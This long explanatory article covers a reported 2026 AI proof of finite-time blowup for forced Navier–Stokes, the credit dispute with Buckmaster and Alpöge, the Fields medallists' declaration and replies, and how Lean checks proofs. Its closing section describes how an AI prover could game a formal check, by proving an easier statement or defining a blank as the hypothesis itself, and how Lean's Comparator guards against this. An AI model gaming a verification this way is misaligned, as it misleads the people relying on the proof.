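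Deleting the force from OpenAI's construction would not close the gap. Constantin and colleagues considered forces that are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point; a force of zero is one example. An analytic force makes the flow analytic too, and the behaviour of an analytic flow in one small region determines it everywhere. OpenAI's vortex is exactly symmetric about its axis near the centre, so under an analytic force the whole flow would have to be symmetric. Constantin and colleagues proved that a symmetric flow obeying the vortex's size estimates cannot break down. This argument does not apply to OpenAI's force, which is smooth but drops to exactly zero beyond a certain distance, as no analytic function except zero can.

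### Euler and the layer cascade

The Navier–Stokes equations become the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, when viscosity is zero. Mathematicians often work on the two together, and many had long expected Euler flows to break down. A singularity in the Euler equations does not imply one in Navier–Stokes, because even slight friction can completely change how the fluid behaves. A proof of breakdown without an external force is stronger than one that uses a smooth force, because zero counts as a smooth force and the starting motion alone has to cause the singularity.

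| Result | Friction | External force | Found by | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, rough force | No | Yes, but not smooth | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | 2023 |
| Euler, smooth force | No | Yes, smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 7 September 2026 |
| Euler, no force | No | No | OpenAI's internal model | 8 September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth force | Yes | Yes, smooth | OpenAI's internal model | 8 September 2026 |

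The approach through forcing came from Diego Córdoba, of Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most researchers were following up 2013 computer simulations that had pointed to an Euler singularity in a cylinder. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation used no computers, and it made him and Córdoba outsiders in the field.

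Laín-Sanclemente, who has worked on the method with both of them, explains it in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (2026). The flow is an infinite sum of layers, each a ripple on a much finer scale than the one before. The force introduces each new layer faintly, and the previous layer distorts it and makes it grow until it is strong enough to do the same to the next. Each round takes far less time than the last, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The layers add little to the fluid's speed but more and more to its vorticity (its local spin), which becomes infinite.

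Tracking every interaction between the layers exactly would be hopeless, so the method drops the small ones and lets the force make up the difference. The force therefore collects infinitely many corrections at ever finer scales, which is why it tended to come out rough. In their 2023 Euler result, the bounds on the force covered its first derivatives but not its second derivatives (Zheng, 2026, *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing*). The Clay problem requires a force that can be differentiated any number of times. Extra layers designed to cancel the roughest parts of the force can make it smoother.

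Alpöge and Buckmaster extended the programme to smooth forces for the Euler equations, the Boussinesq equations (which describe fluids of slightly varying density), and flow through porous material. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026), the paper on porous material, describes how the mathematicians used Anthropic's Claude to identify the main elements of the earlier proof and reproduce it. The mathematicians supplied ideas for adapting the construction, while Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote most of the text, kept track of the constants and formalised the argument in Lean.

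Terence Tao's blog post on this work, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, described it as a breakthrough that stopped short of Navier–Stokes. There was little disagreement, at least, about who deserved credit for the basic idea. Buckmaster himself credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with it and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) noted that OpenAI's strategy was closely related to theirs and to work by Fan Zheng, and that OpenAI's paper cited them.

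### OpenAI's account of the work

OpenAI says it began training the internal model on 28 August. It says rumours it heard on 1 September prompted it to begin its effort on the Millennium Prize problems that day. The training was already under way, so the rumours cannot have prompted it.

According to the rumours, somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents were copies of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gave some groups of agents versions of the question aimed at statements A and B, and gave others versions aimed at C and D. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

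The agents first solved a question that OpenAI had included as an easier one. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours and proved that the Euler equations can break down without any force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It replaced the model with a further-trained version when one became available. Staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that later found the Navier–Stokes proof.

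That group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. If the Euler agents were among the first, the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes took less than 40 hours. The work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

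Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the computing cost at several million dollars, which few mathematicians could spend on a rumour. Willison calculated that the roughly 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would have cost $6.5 million at that price, which agrees with Bubeck's estimate, although OpenAI has never published a price for the internal model.

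### The two accounts, day by day

| Date | OpenAI's account | Buckmaster's account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | | He and Alpöge obtain the Euler and Boussinesq results with smooth forcing |
| 22 August | | They verify the Euler proof in Lean and start making it readable |
| 28 August | Training of the internal model begins | |
| Tuesday 1 September | Staff hear rumours and launch the agents | |
| Thursday 3 September | | He emails an OpenAI mathematician, who asks for details and offers computing power |
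| Friday 4 September | | OpenAI asks to meet that day; he suggests the following week |
| Saturday 5 September | The agents reach the Navier–Stokes proof | |
| Sunday 6 September | The Lean check ends; OpenAI offers a joint announcement | He speaks twice with Bubeck and a colleague, and declines two proposals |
| Monday 7 September | | He publishes the results and his statement shortly before midnight |
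| Tuesday 8 September | OpenAI publishes the proof; Bubeck denies using the others' work | |

Buckmaster says the collaboration was private and did not involve New York University or Anthropic, and that progress was slow for most of a year before the August results. He called the first proof of the Euler result that Alpöge sent him, which an AI model had written, "the most horrendous I have ever read". They had meant to spend weeks on a proper version, but published early after hearing that OpenAI knew of their progress. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

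OpenAI agrees that its effort began after a rumour that turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster, and that they were first to the forced Euler result. The rumour that they had solved a Millennium problem was wrong. They believed they had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but Lean had not finished checking it. Willison compared the case to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it.

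OpenAI and Buckmaster give different accounts of when contact began. OpenAI says in its post that it approached Alpöge and Buckmaster after finishing the Lean check on 6 September. Buckmaster says he emailed an OpenAI mathematician on 3 September, while the agents were running, and got a reply the same day asking for details so that the two sides could avoid competing. In his email he described the rumour and said that he and Alpöge had work they were confident in, but he included no mathematics and did not name the problem. If his account is right, OpenAI left out of its post that at least one of its mathematicians had already known for three days that another group was about to publish.

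Buckmaster also objects to how OpenAI described the proof to him. He says that Bubeck had told Alpöge there was very little human input, and that he heard on the call that the model had simply been given the problem statement. As the call went on and colleagues sent corrections, he learned that a team had worked on it, tried several approaches and given the model easier problems first. OpenAI's post two days later describes much the same process as the corrected account, so the disagreement is over what its staff said at first.

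Buckmaster also found it suspicious that OpenAI had used forcing at all. He wrote that hardly anyone else was taking that route and that a model would not find it within days from the problem statement alone. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing after learning of his work. OpenAI says it had covered all four statements from the start. Statements C and D explicitly mention a force, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, so an agent assigned to C had good reason to try forcing. The choice of method is therefore weaker evidence than Buckmaster suggests. Logs of what OpenAI asked each group to do, and when, could settle the point, and the company says it offered to show him and Alpöge all its prompts.

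### The dispute over Alpöge's authorship

According to Buckmaster, OpenAI made two proposals on Sunday 6 September. In one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post the Navier–Stokes proof the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledging that an internal OpenAI model had found it. He says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author and complained that Alpöge's job at Anthropic made things difficult. When Buckmaster said he would go public, he writes, he was asked why he would ruin his career.

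Bubeck answered on X on 8 September. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that he denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and apologised for one remark. He said he had contacted Alpöge first, with good intentions, to coordinate the two releases. On the call with Buckmaster, he was surprised to learn that they had solved Euler, not Navier–Stokes, and the two sides then discussed options. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him within half an hour.

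The two versions could both be true, because Buckmaster's second proposal was about a paper on OpenAI's proof, while Bubeck's denial was about Alpöge's credit for his work with Buckmaster. Willison, summarising the exchange that evening, wrote that OpenAI had been clear that it would not invite Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

That offer was odd in any case, because Buckmaster had not seen the proof and, by his account, had heard only that it was about 100 pages long. A paper under his name would have given OpenAI's result a human author who had not found it, a practice OpenAI had argued against in August. The paper would also have separated him from his collaborator on the related work. Buckmaster refused both proposals. No recording or transcript of the calls is public.

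### Did their drafts reach the model?

For most of a year, Alpöge and Buckmaster had put their drafts into Codex. On the call, Buckmaster asked whether the internal model had had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI's staff told him that it had not looked at users' data. He writes that nobody answered when he repeated the question about training. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

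One way the drafts could have mattered is if somebody at OpenAI, or one of its agents, had read them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its publication and that they accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. At a press briefing, Bubeck said, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Nobody has produced evidence against these denials.

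The other way is through training. OpenAI uses some of its customers' data to improve its models, after removing whatever links the data to a person. This would remove an author's name from a draft but could leave the mathematics intact. In the same paragraph as its denial, the company wrote that "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that such de-identified data from Alpöge and Buckmaster's use of its products had helped.

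Alpöge and Buckmaster's drafts existed early enough to have been used in training OpenAI's internal model. The pair had their main results by 15 August, nearly two weeks before training began, and had put earlier drafts into Codex long before. This timing does not show that the drafts were used. OpenAI has published nothing about which user data went into the model, and outsiders cannot search the training data or settle the question by training the same model without the drafts.

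OpenAI's post also argued that the proofs differ significantly and that in the Euler case even the theorems differ. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since a model that had simply absorbed the forced Euler proof would more likely have reproduced that result than proved a stronger one. But a model could also learn from a draft that a certain kind of layer works, and then use that idea in a different proof.

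Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use the leading labs' tools on unpublished discoveries. OpenAI's answer leaves them in an uncomfortable position, because the company that supplies the tool may also be working on the same problem with a stronger model than its customers can buy, and it cannot tell them for certain what their drafts contributed. Willison complained that companies never explain what "used to improve model performance" means in practice.

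### How alike are the proofs?

At the press briefing, Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem with a totally different method from Alpöge and Buckmaster's. Howlett reported this but added that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. Papers published since September make both comparisons look too simple.

In October, Zheng (2026) explained the unforced Euler proof in *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing*. Like the cascade of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the construction adds successive oscillating layers to a smooth flow. Unlike the cascade, it has no force to absorb the errors, so the proof has to correct each layer exactly to make the flow solve the Euler equations at every stage. It then adds up the layers' starting velocities to get a single initial motion that leads to the breakdown. This is a real advance on the forced proofs,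 but "totally different" overstates how much it differs from them.

The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to classify. Laín-Sanclemente lists both of OpenAI's manuscripts as examples of the layer cascade. He contrasts the cascade with self-similar solutions, in which the flow keeps the same shape as it shrinks. But in Lei and Ren's version of the Navier–Stokes proof, the main component is an approximately self-similar vortex, and the oscillating pulses then cancel what the vortex leaves unbalanced. On that reading, the proof combines ideas from both approaches.

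All these constructions derive from earlier published work, and both groups had read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. A resemblance to Alpöge and Buckmaster's work is therefore not evidence that their drafts reached the model.

Alpöge and Buckmaster kept working, and in November they and Matei Coiculescu published their own proof that the Euler equations can break down without a force, in a periodic box instead of unbounded space. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, say that their construction follows the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They build it from waves that each amplify the next. To correct errors without a force, they choose where each particle of fluid should end up and work out the starting velocity that takes it there. The speed of their flow stays bounded even at the moment of breakdown,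 but the vorticity becomes infinite at one point.

Laín-Sanclemente also cites a 20 November manuscript by Alpöge and Buckmaster, "Finite-time blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations". The title does not indicate whether a force acts on the fluid. If none does, the result would contradict Clay's statement A or B, which OpenAI's theorem did not address.

### The Clay prize

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the million-dollar prize. Buckmaster says its staff had offered to say publicly that he and Alpöge deserved the prize, although at that point neither had a proof of the full Navier–Stokes result.

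TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* noted that the Clay institute's rules require a two-year wait after publication in an approved academic outlet before it can consider an award. Even if the wait ran from OpenAI's own release, the institute could not consider one before September 2028.

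## What did the Fields medallists object to?

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists publicly objected to the way AI companies use mathematics. They argued that a race to solve famous problems can damage the understanding mathematicians hoped to gain from them. They did not say that any result was wrong, and they accepted that AI models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

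The declaration's title borrows "misalignment" from AI safety, where a misaligned system pursues goals other than the intended ones. The medallists applied the word to the companies, whose goals they contrasted with those of mathematicians. They did not mention OpenAI or the Navier–Stokes problem, although The Economist wrote the same day that OpenAI's methods had outraged top mathematicians.

Several people published replies within a week. The replies did little to weaken the complaints about careless writing and missing credit. They were more effective against the claims that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics and that the companies' decisions will largely determine what happens to the field.

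### How the declaration came about

Tao (2026) wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a blog post that reproduces the medallists' declaration, that it "grew out of discussions between ourselves over the last week". He regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely, as was done for the Leiden Declaration, but said that the group had judged the situation too urgent to wait. Le Monde published a French version of the declaration the same day.

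Tao had made part of the argument two days earlier. In remarks that Willison quoted on 9 September, he warned that AI was using up good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He said even a rumour that somebody was working on a problem could now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project had time to develop. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas with each other.

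Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, but he now called the video "that infamous advertisement". Other mathematicians had begun organising before the Navier–Stokes proof, and in the same week they launched the Association for Human Mathematics. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an early signatory of the declaration, told Howlett that many had come to see the relationship between mathematics and AI companies as "both harmful and short-sighted".

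The first signatories had won their medals over a span of 48 years:

| Medal year | First signatories |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Pierre Deligne |
| 1986 | Simon Donaldson |
| 1990 | Shigefumi Mori |
| 1994 | Pierre-Louis Lions, Efim Zelmanov |
| 1998 | Maxim Kontsevich, Curt McMullen |
| 2006 | Andrei Okounkov, Terence Tao, Wendelin Werner |
| 2010 | Elon Lindenstrauss, Ngô Bảo Châu, Stanislav Smirnov, Cédric Villani |
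| 2014 | Artur Avila, Manjul Bhargava, Martin Hairer |
| 2018 | Caucher Birkar, Alessio Figalli, Peter Scholze |
| 2022 | Hugo Duminil-Copin, June Huh, James Maynard, Maryna Viazovska |
| 2026 | Yu Deng |

All four winners from 2010 and all four from 2022 signed. Timothy Gowers (1998) and Edward Witten (1990), who both joined AGMAI later that month, are not on the list. Neither is Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 medallist who had already announced that he would join OpenAI.

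The medallists invited others to sign, and M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, wrote in Proofs and Prompts that the declaration's website listed more than 7,200 people by 16 September. The Leiden Declaration had grown far more slowly, and The Next Web reported that it had 37 verified signatories on its first day. The comparison is weak evidence of which text mathematicians preferred, because the medallists were more famous and published in a week when the Navier–Stokes proof was in the news. People may also have signed without agreeing with every sentence.

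### The argument, step by step

The medallists began by describing famous problems as "landmarks and lighthouses" by which mathematicians measure how well they understand a subject. A problem becomes famous because known methods have failed on it, so whoever solves it has probably found a new method. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has few uses itself. Andrew Wiles's proof of it in the 1990s mattered to specialists because it established a deep connection between two areas of number theory, and others later used his methods.

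AI companies treat the same problems as benchmarks, or tests of whether a model can solve them and perhaps how fast. Mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) made a similar complaint that month in the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, writing that AI companies see research mathematics "as an advertising opportunity". They were protesting against an event planned for 30 October, where participants would use $2 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to prompt AI models to solve open research problems.

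The medallists therefore concluded that solving problems quickly can defeat their purpose. They called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of "conceptual understanding and insight". A solution used to be good evidence that somebody had understood something new, but a model can produce one without anybody gaining that understanding.

That alone would deprive mathematicians of a way to measure progress, but not yet of any understanding. To show that understanding would also suffer, the medallists needed to claim that people learn by struggling with open problems, and that fewer will struggle with a problem once a machine has solved it. They wrote that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". They also described giving students problems mainly to develop the students' skills. If an AI solves a student's problem first, the student may lose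 both the training and the result.

The medallists also objected to how companies publish. They wrote that companies often rush out solutions before anyone has written them up properly, separated out the new methods or cited earlier work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". The missing credit in OpenAI's ten August results supports this concern. However, OpenAI had taken more care over the unit-distance result in May.

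Finally, the medallists argued that an AI's ideas "would never become fully alive" without "willing mathematicians" to develop them and connect them to the rest of mathematics. The people who wrote expositions of OpenAI's proofs in the following weeks did this work. The Caltech letter added that this work is unpaid and that the companies do not acknowledge it.

The declaration ends without specific demands, so even a company that agreed with it would not have known what to change. The medallists accepted that AI could enhance and accelerate the study of mathematics, and that their profession would have to adapt. But they wrote that the benefit or harm would "in large part be determined" by the people who control the technology, and called for urgent action from mathematicians, companies and society. They did not say whether a company should wait before announcing a proof, hire people to explain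 it or leave some problems alone.

### Is understanding the primary goal?

Gowers disputed the step about the primary goal. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, posted on 17 September, Gowers (2026) repeated a point from an essay he had written 25 years earlier. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others have the opposite priorities. Most fall somewhere in between, and Gowers thought this variety had been good for the field. He worried that readers would take the declaration to mean that one attitude was right and that a large share of mathematicians, himself included, had the wrong temperament.

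Gowers also said that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, gets its Pro models free and has had early access to some models, usually by a few days, but that OpenAI has never paid him. He also has a reason to resent AI, because his group at Cambridge had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, and language models learned to prove them without any of the group's insights.

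He agreed that mathematics is in crisis, and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case that no two positive cubes add up to a third. He worked out the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those differences. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He discovered that the repeated differences of nth powers always settle at n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This did not prove the theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials when he met them later.

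Gowers told the story in support of the medallists, but it also slightly weakens their argument. He did not know that Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. People can still learn from a solved problem if they have not looked up the answer. But professional mathematicians can rarely publish a second proof as a major result, and an early-career researcher cannot easily spend two years on an exercise. The harm therefore depends partly on how universities and journals reward people.

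Tsimerman is one of the mathematicians Gowers had in mind. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he does mathematics because he loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it, not for its beauty. He too worries that the field is in jeopardy. AI threatens a mathematician who wants to be first more directly than one who wants to understand, since an AI-generated proof takes away the chance to be first but still leaves something to understand.

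So Gowers's objection undermines the claim that all mathematicians share one primary goal, but not the worry about losing open problems. A weaker form of the claim also survives. Gowers suspected that most signatories cared less about any individual's understanding than about the understanding a whole community builds up. That collective understanding could suffer even if mathematicians have different motives, because people competing to solve problems used to add to it as they worked, and machines may not.

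### Can mathematics absorb proofs that nobody understands?

Timothy Nguyen, the Google DeepMind mathematician, accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In his reply, also in Proofs and Prompts, he argued that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding, and even of a valid proof, many times. They moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. They routinely use theorems they have never fully understood. On this view, mathematicians can build on a computer-verified proof whether or not they understand it.

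He expected that groups of mathematicians would still interpret AI-written proofs, and suggested that having too many proofs might be useful because it would force people to decide what is worth understanding. If famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, he wrote, that is itself a discovery. He compared the change to finding longitude at sea, which once took enormous effort and attracted large rewards, and which nobody now regrets leaving to satellites.

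Nguyen's history is good evidence that mathematics can survive proofs that no individual grasps, and it weakens the suggestion that such proofs will by themselves put problem-solving at odds with understanding. The navigation example is less convincing. A sailor wants to know where the ship is, and a satellite receiver provides that. A mathematician who has worked on the Navier–Stokes equations for ten years usually wants to know how a fluid can break down, and learning that it can is only a small part of that. The example fits engineers and scientists who need a theorem to be true and don't care why it is.

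He also left parts of the declaration unanswered. The medallists were worried about the pace of change, but the changes he listed took place over centuries. He did not discuss credit or citations. He agreed with the medallists that ideas need people to carry them on, saying that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret a machine's proof, but he was more confident than they were that those people would turn up.

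The economist Joshua Gans compared the loss to the end of browsing in libraries. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, recalled going to the shelves for one book in the 1980s and often finding a better one beside it. Online search ended that, although libraries tried for a time to imitate it with a "look around" feature. Something similar could happen in mathematics, where people trying to prove one thing often discover another. Gans also mentioned that he had not set foot in a library for decades, so even a real loss does not necessarily make people go back to the old way.

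### Does the profession live up to its own goal?

Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who worked in Berkeley's mathematics department for 18 years, wrote that the medallists were right about the companies. But Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, rejected their description of mathematicians. They had called students and ideas the profession's most precious resources, "and these we nurture with great care". Pachter went through the careers of people whose work matters to the theory of fluids and related equations:

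- Juliusz Schauder, whose methods are still in use, taught in a high school because antisemitism kept him out of university posts. He asked mathematicians abroad for help after the Nazis came to power, many declined, and the Germans murdered him.
- Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved in 1958 that two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth. The Fields Medal committee shortlisted her that year and chose two men.
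- Karen Uhlenbeck, later the first woman to win the Abel Prize, heard while looking for a job around 1970 that "people did not hire women".

For 35 years, Berkeley itself kept Julia Robinson, who worked on one of the most famous problems in logic, from teaching mathematics. According to Pachter, it also lost a government grant because it mentored students poorly. He noted that only one of the 25 signatories was a woman, and that the signatories had rushed out their own letter despite objecting to rushed announcements.

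Most of these cases are decades old, and losing a prize is weak evidence of neglect. The remark about haste is fair, but an open letter does not need the references that a proof does. Pachter still shows that the medallists described their profession as it ought to be. Their case against the companies doesn't depend on that description, because a department that treats its students badly can still lose something when an AI solves the students' problems.

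Doğan's criticism is more damaging because it concerns present-day incentives. He agreed that mathematics is about understanding, but universities judge young researchers by their publication lists, departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. He thought it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He considered the complaint that companies and mathematicians have different goals too obvious to need saying, and thought 25 medallists had wasted a chance to push their own institutions to change.

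Mathematicians were ranking achievements by famous problems solved before the companies did, as with the Millennium problems. The complaint about benchmarks therefore needs a qualification. The companies adopted mathematicians' own measure but left out most of what had gone with it, such as the talks, the teaching and the slow writing-up.

### Who can change the outcome?

The economist Tyler Cowen disputed the claim that the people in control of AI will largely determine whether mathematics benefits. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) wrote on 12 September, correctly, that the medallists had given "no actual argument for that proposition". He expected the outcome to depend more on how well mathematicians adapt. Nothing stops them from giving jobs, pay and status to people who explain a theorem that an AI has already proved. He also thought that somebody might find ways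 to use AI to produce and teach understanding, and that mathematicians were best placed to lead that work.

A week after the declaration, Grant Sanderson, who makes the popular 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, made a similar proposal in *If math is more than proof*, which Tao published on his own blog. Sanderson (2026) accepted that proofs had served as a proxy for understanding and asked what should replace them. He suggested that mathematicians define "motivated explanation" and give new and compelling ones the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. He hoped this would also show outsiders what mathematicians contribute when a machine can write the proof.

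By November, the number theorist Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago had similarly concluded that mathematicians should direct their efforts at hiring, publishing and training students, because they have far more control over these than over trillion-dollar companies. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) also called the papers from OpenAI's October release "atrociously written" and said that they broke the community's expectations about attribution.

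Cowen and Calegari are right about careers. If a young mathematician can't get a job by explaining an AI's proof, only universities can fix that. But universities can't decide when OpenAI announces a result, whether it shows the proof to the people whose work it used, or whether it publishes its failed attempts. And a hiring committee that began rewarding explanation in 2026 would take years to affect who stays in the field, far longer than OpenAI needs to produce another batch of proofs. The declaration's claim about control is too broad when applied to the future of mathematics as a whole, but it holds for how companies release results.

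### Did OpenAI reply?

OpenAI does not seem to have published a direct answer to the declaration between 11 and 21 September. The closest thing was a remark by Dan Roberts, a research lead at the company, in 澎湃新闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, a Chinese news report on the protests. He said OpenAI recognised that AI's rapid progress in mathematics would be disruptive, and that it wanted more exchange with mathematicians. He did not address missing credit or the use of famous problems as benchmarks.

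The same report said that OpenAI had withdrawn its sponsorship of the Caltech event after the open letter. This was a concrete but small concession, and it did not affect OpenAI's own researchers, who were still running the internal model on open problems. The company was also talking privately to mathematicians about advice on releasing the results, a step that Hairer later attributed to the declaration.

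## What does a computer-checked proof leave unsettled?

A Lean check shows that a theorem, exactly as written in code, follows from a few standard axioms. It does not show that the code states the problem mathematicians had in mind, that the answer is new, or that the proof credits the people whose ideas it uses. It also doesn't explain the proof. Readers who want to judge the model need to know how many other problems it failed to solve, which the check doesn't show either.

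### How Lean checks a proof

An author states a theorem in Lean using definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, or by supplying new ones. The author then writes a script of commands that, for example, split a claim into cases or apply a known lemma. Lean runs the script and builds a proof term, a complete derivation in its underlying logic. Lean's small core program, the kernel, then checks the derivation.

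Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that mistakes in Lean outside its kernel do not matter much, because the kernel checks the finished derivation regardless of how Lean produced it. Anyone can also export the derivation and run it through a separate checker, such as Nanoda, written independently in another programming language.

Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on. Three are standard, and any others need an explanation. The list also reveals gaps, because Lean treats "sorry", the placeholder for a missing step, as an extra axiom. Rute (2025) opened a discussion of such safeguards, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, on the Lean community's message board, where another user, Niels Voss, described past failures. In April 2025, for example, someone noticed that several published proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid. A bug in an old version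 of Lean had filled gaps with "sorry" without any warning, which listing the axioms would have revealed.

Lean's developers take the risk seriously, and their reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. A false theorem could get past the kernel only if the kernel had a bug, and past several checkers only if they all shared a bug, so a proof that passes these checks is, for practical purposes, correct.

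The remaining risk is that the statement proved in Lean is not the theorem the author intended. Lean's definitions sometimes differ from the ones mathematicians normally use. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n is therefore false in Lean, because it fails at n = 0. An author who overlooks such a convention can prove the wrong theorem, and Lean's kernel will still accept the proof.

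### Does the formal statement match the open problem?

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, posted to the same message board on 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) wrote that Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean by itself, and asked whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, replied that someone who knew the problem had to confirm the statement first. About three hours after the first post, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems site, answered that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

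The problem is about sums of powers. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the powers in order, starting from the power zero, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. Can every sufficiently large whole number be written as a sum of entries in this list, using each entry at most once? Erdős asked this for any set of bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

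This version has a short solution. By Brown's criterion, the sums from a list that starts with 1 reach every whole number if no entry exceeds the total of all earlier entries by more than 1. Let x be the next entry. The powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least x − 1. Every entry therefore meets the criterion, and the sums reach every whole number.

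The version in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li starts the list at a higher power and requires that the bases have no common factor. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the list might begin 3, 4, 7, 9. No sum of entries gives 1, 2, 5 or 6, so the short argument fails immediately. The question becomes whether every number past some point is a sum of entries, which Aristotle's proof did not address.

Erdős had posed the easier version in two problem collections in 1997, and Bloom speculated that he might have miswritten it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis". Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran the system, believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the problem's web page. The result could therefore leave the harder question unanswered without any mistake in Lean,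 and only someone who knew the 1996 paper could notice the difference.

Sometimes the original wording has no single correct translation. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* mentions problem 741, part of which uses the word "density" without specifying which kind. It could reasonably mean exact, upper or lower density. An AI system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the claim for lower density remains open.

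Lean's developers offer a tool that deals with part of this problem. Somebody whom the reader trusts writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement with "sorry" where the proof should go. The AI system or its owner supplies a solution file. Lean's *Comparator* then builds both files in isolation, since Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, and accepts the solution only if three conditions hold:

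- It proves the same statement as the challenge file, with the same underlying definitions.
- It uses only the permitted axioms.
- The kernel accepts the whole proof when the tool replays it.

An AI system therefore cannot swap in an easier theorem or redefine a term. The protection is weaker when a challenge leaves a blank for the solver. Suppose a challenge asks for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to X, where the solver is meant to fill in X with "true" or "false". The solver can instead define X as the Riemann hypothesis and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. According to the tool's documentation, such cases always need a further check, possibly by a person.

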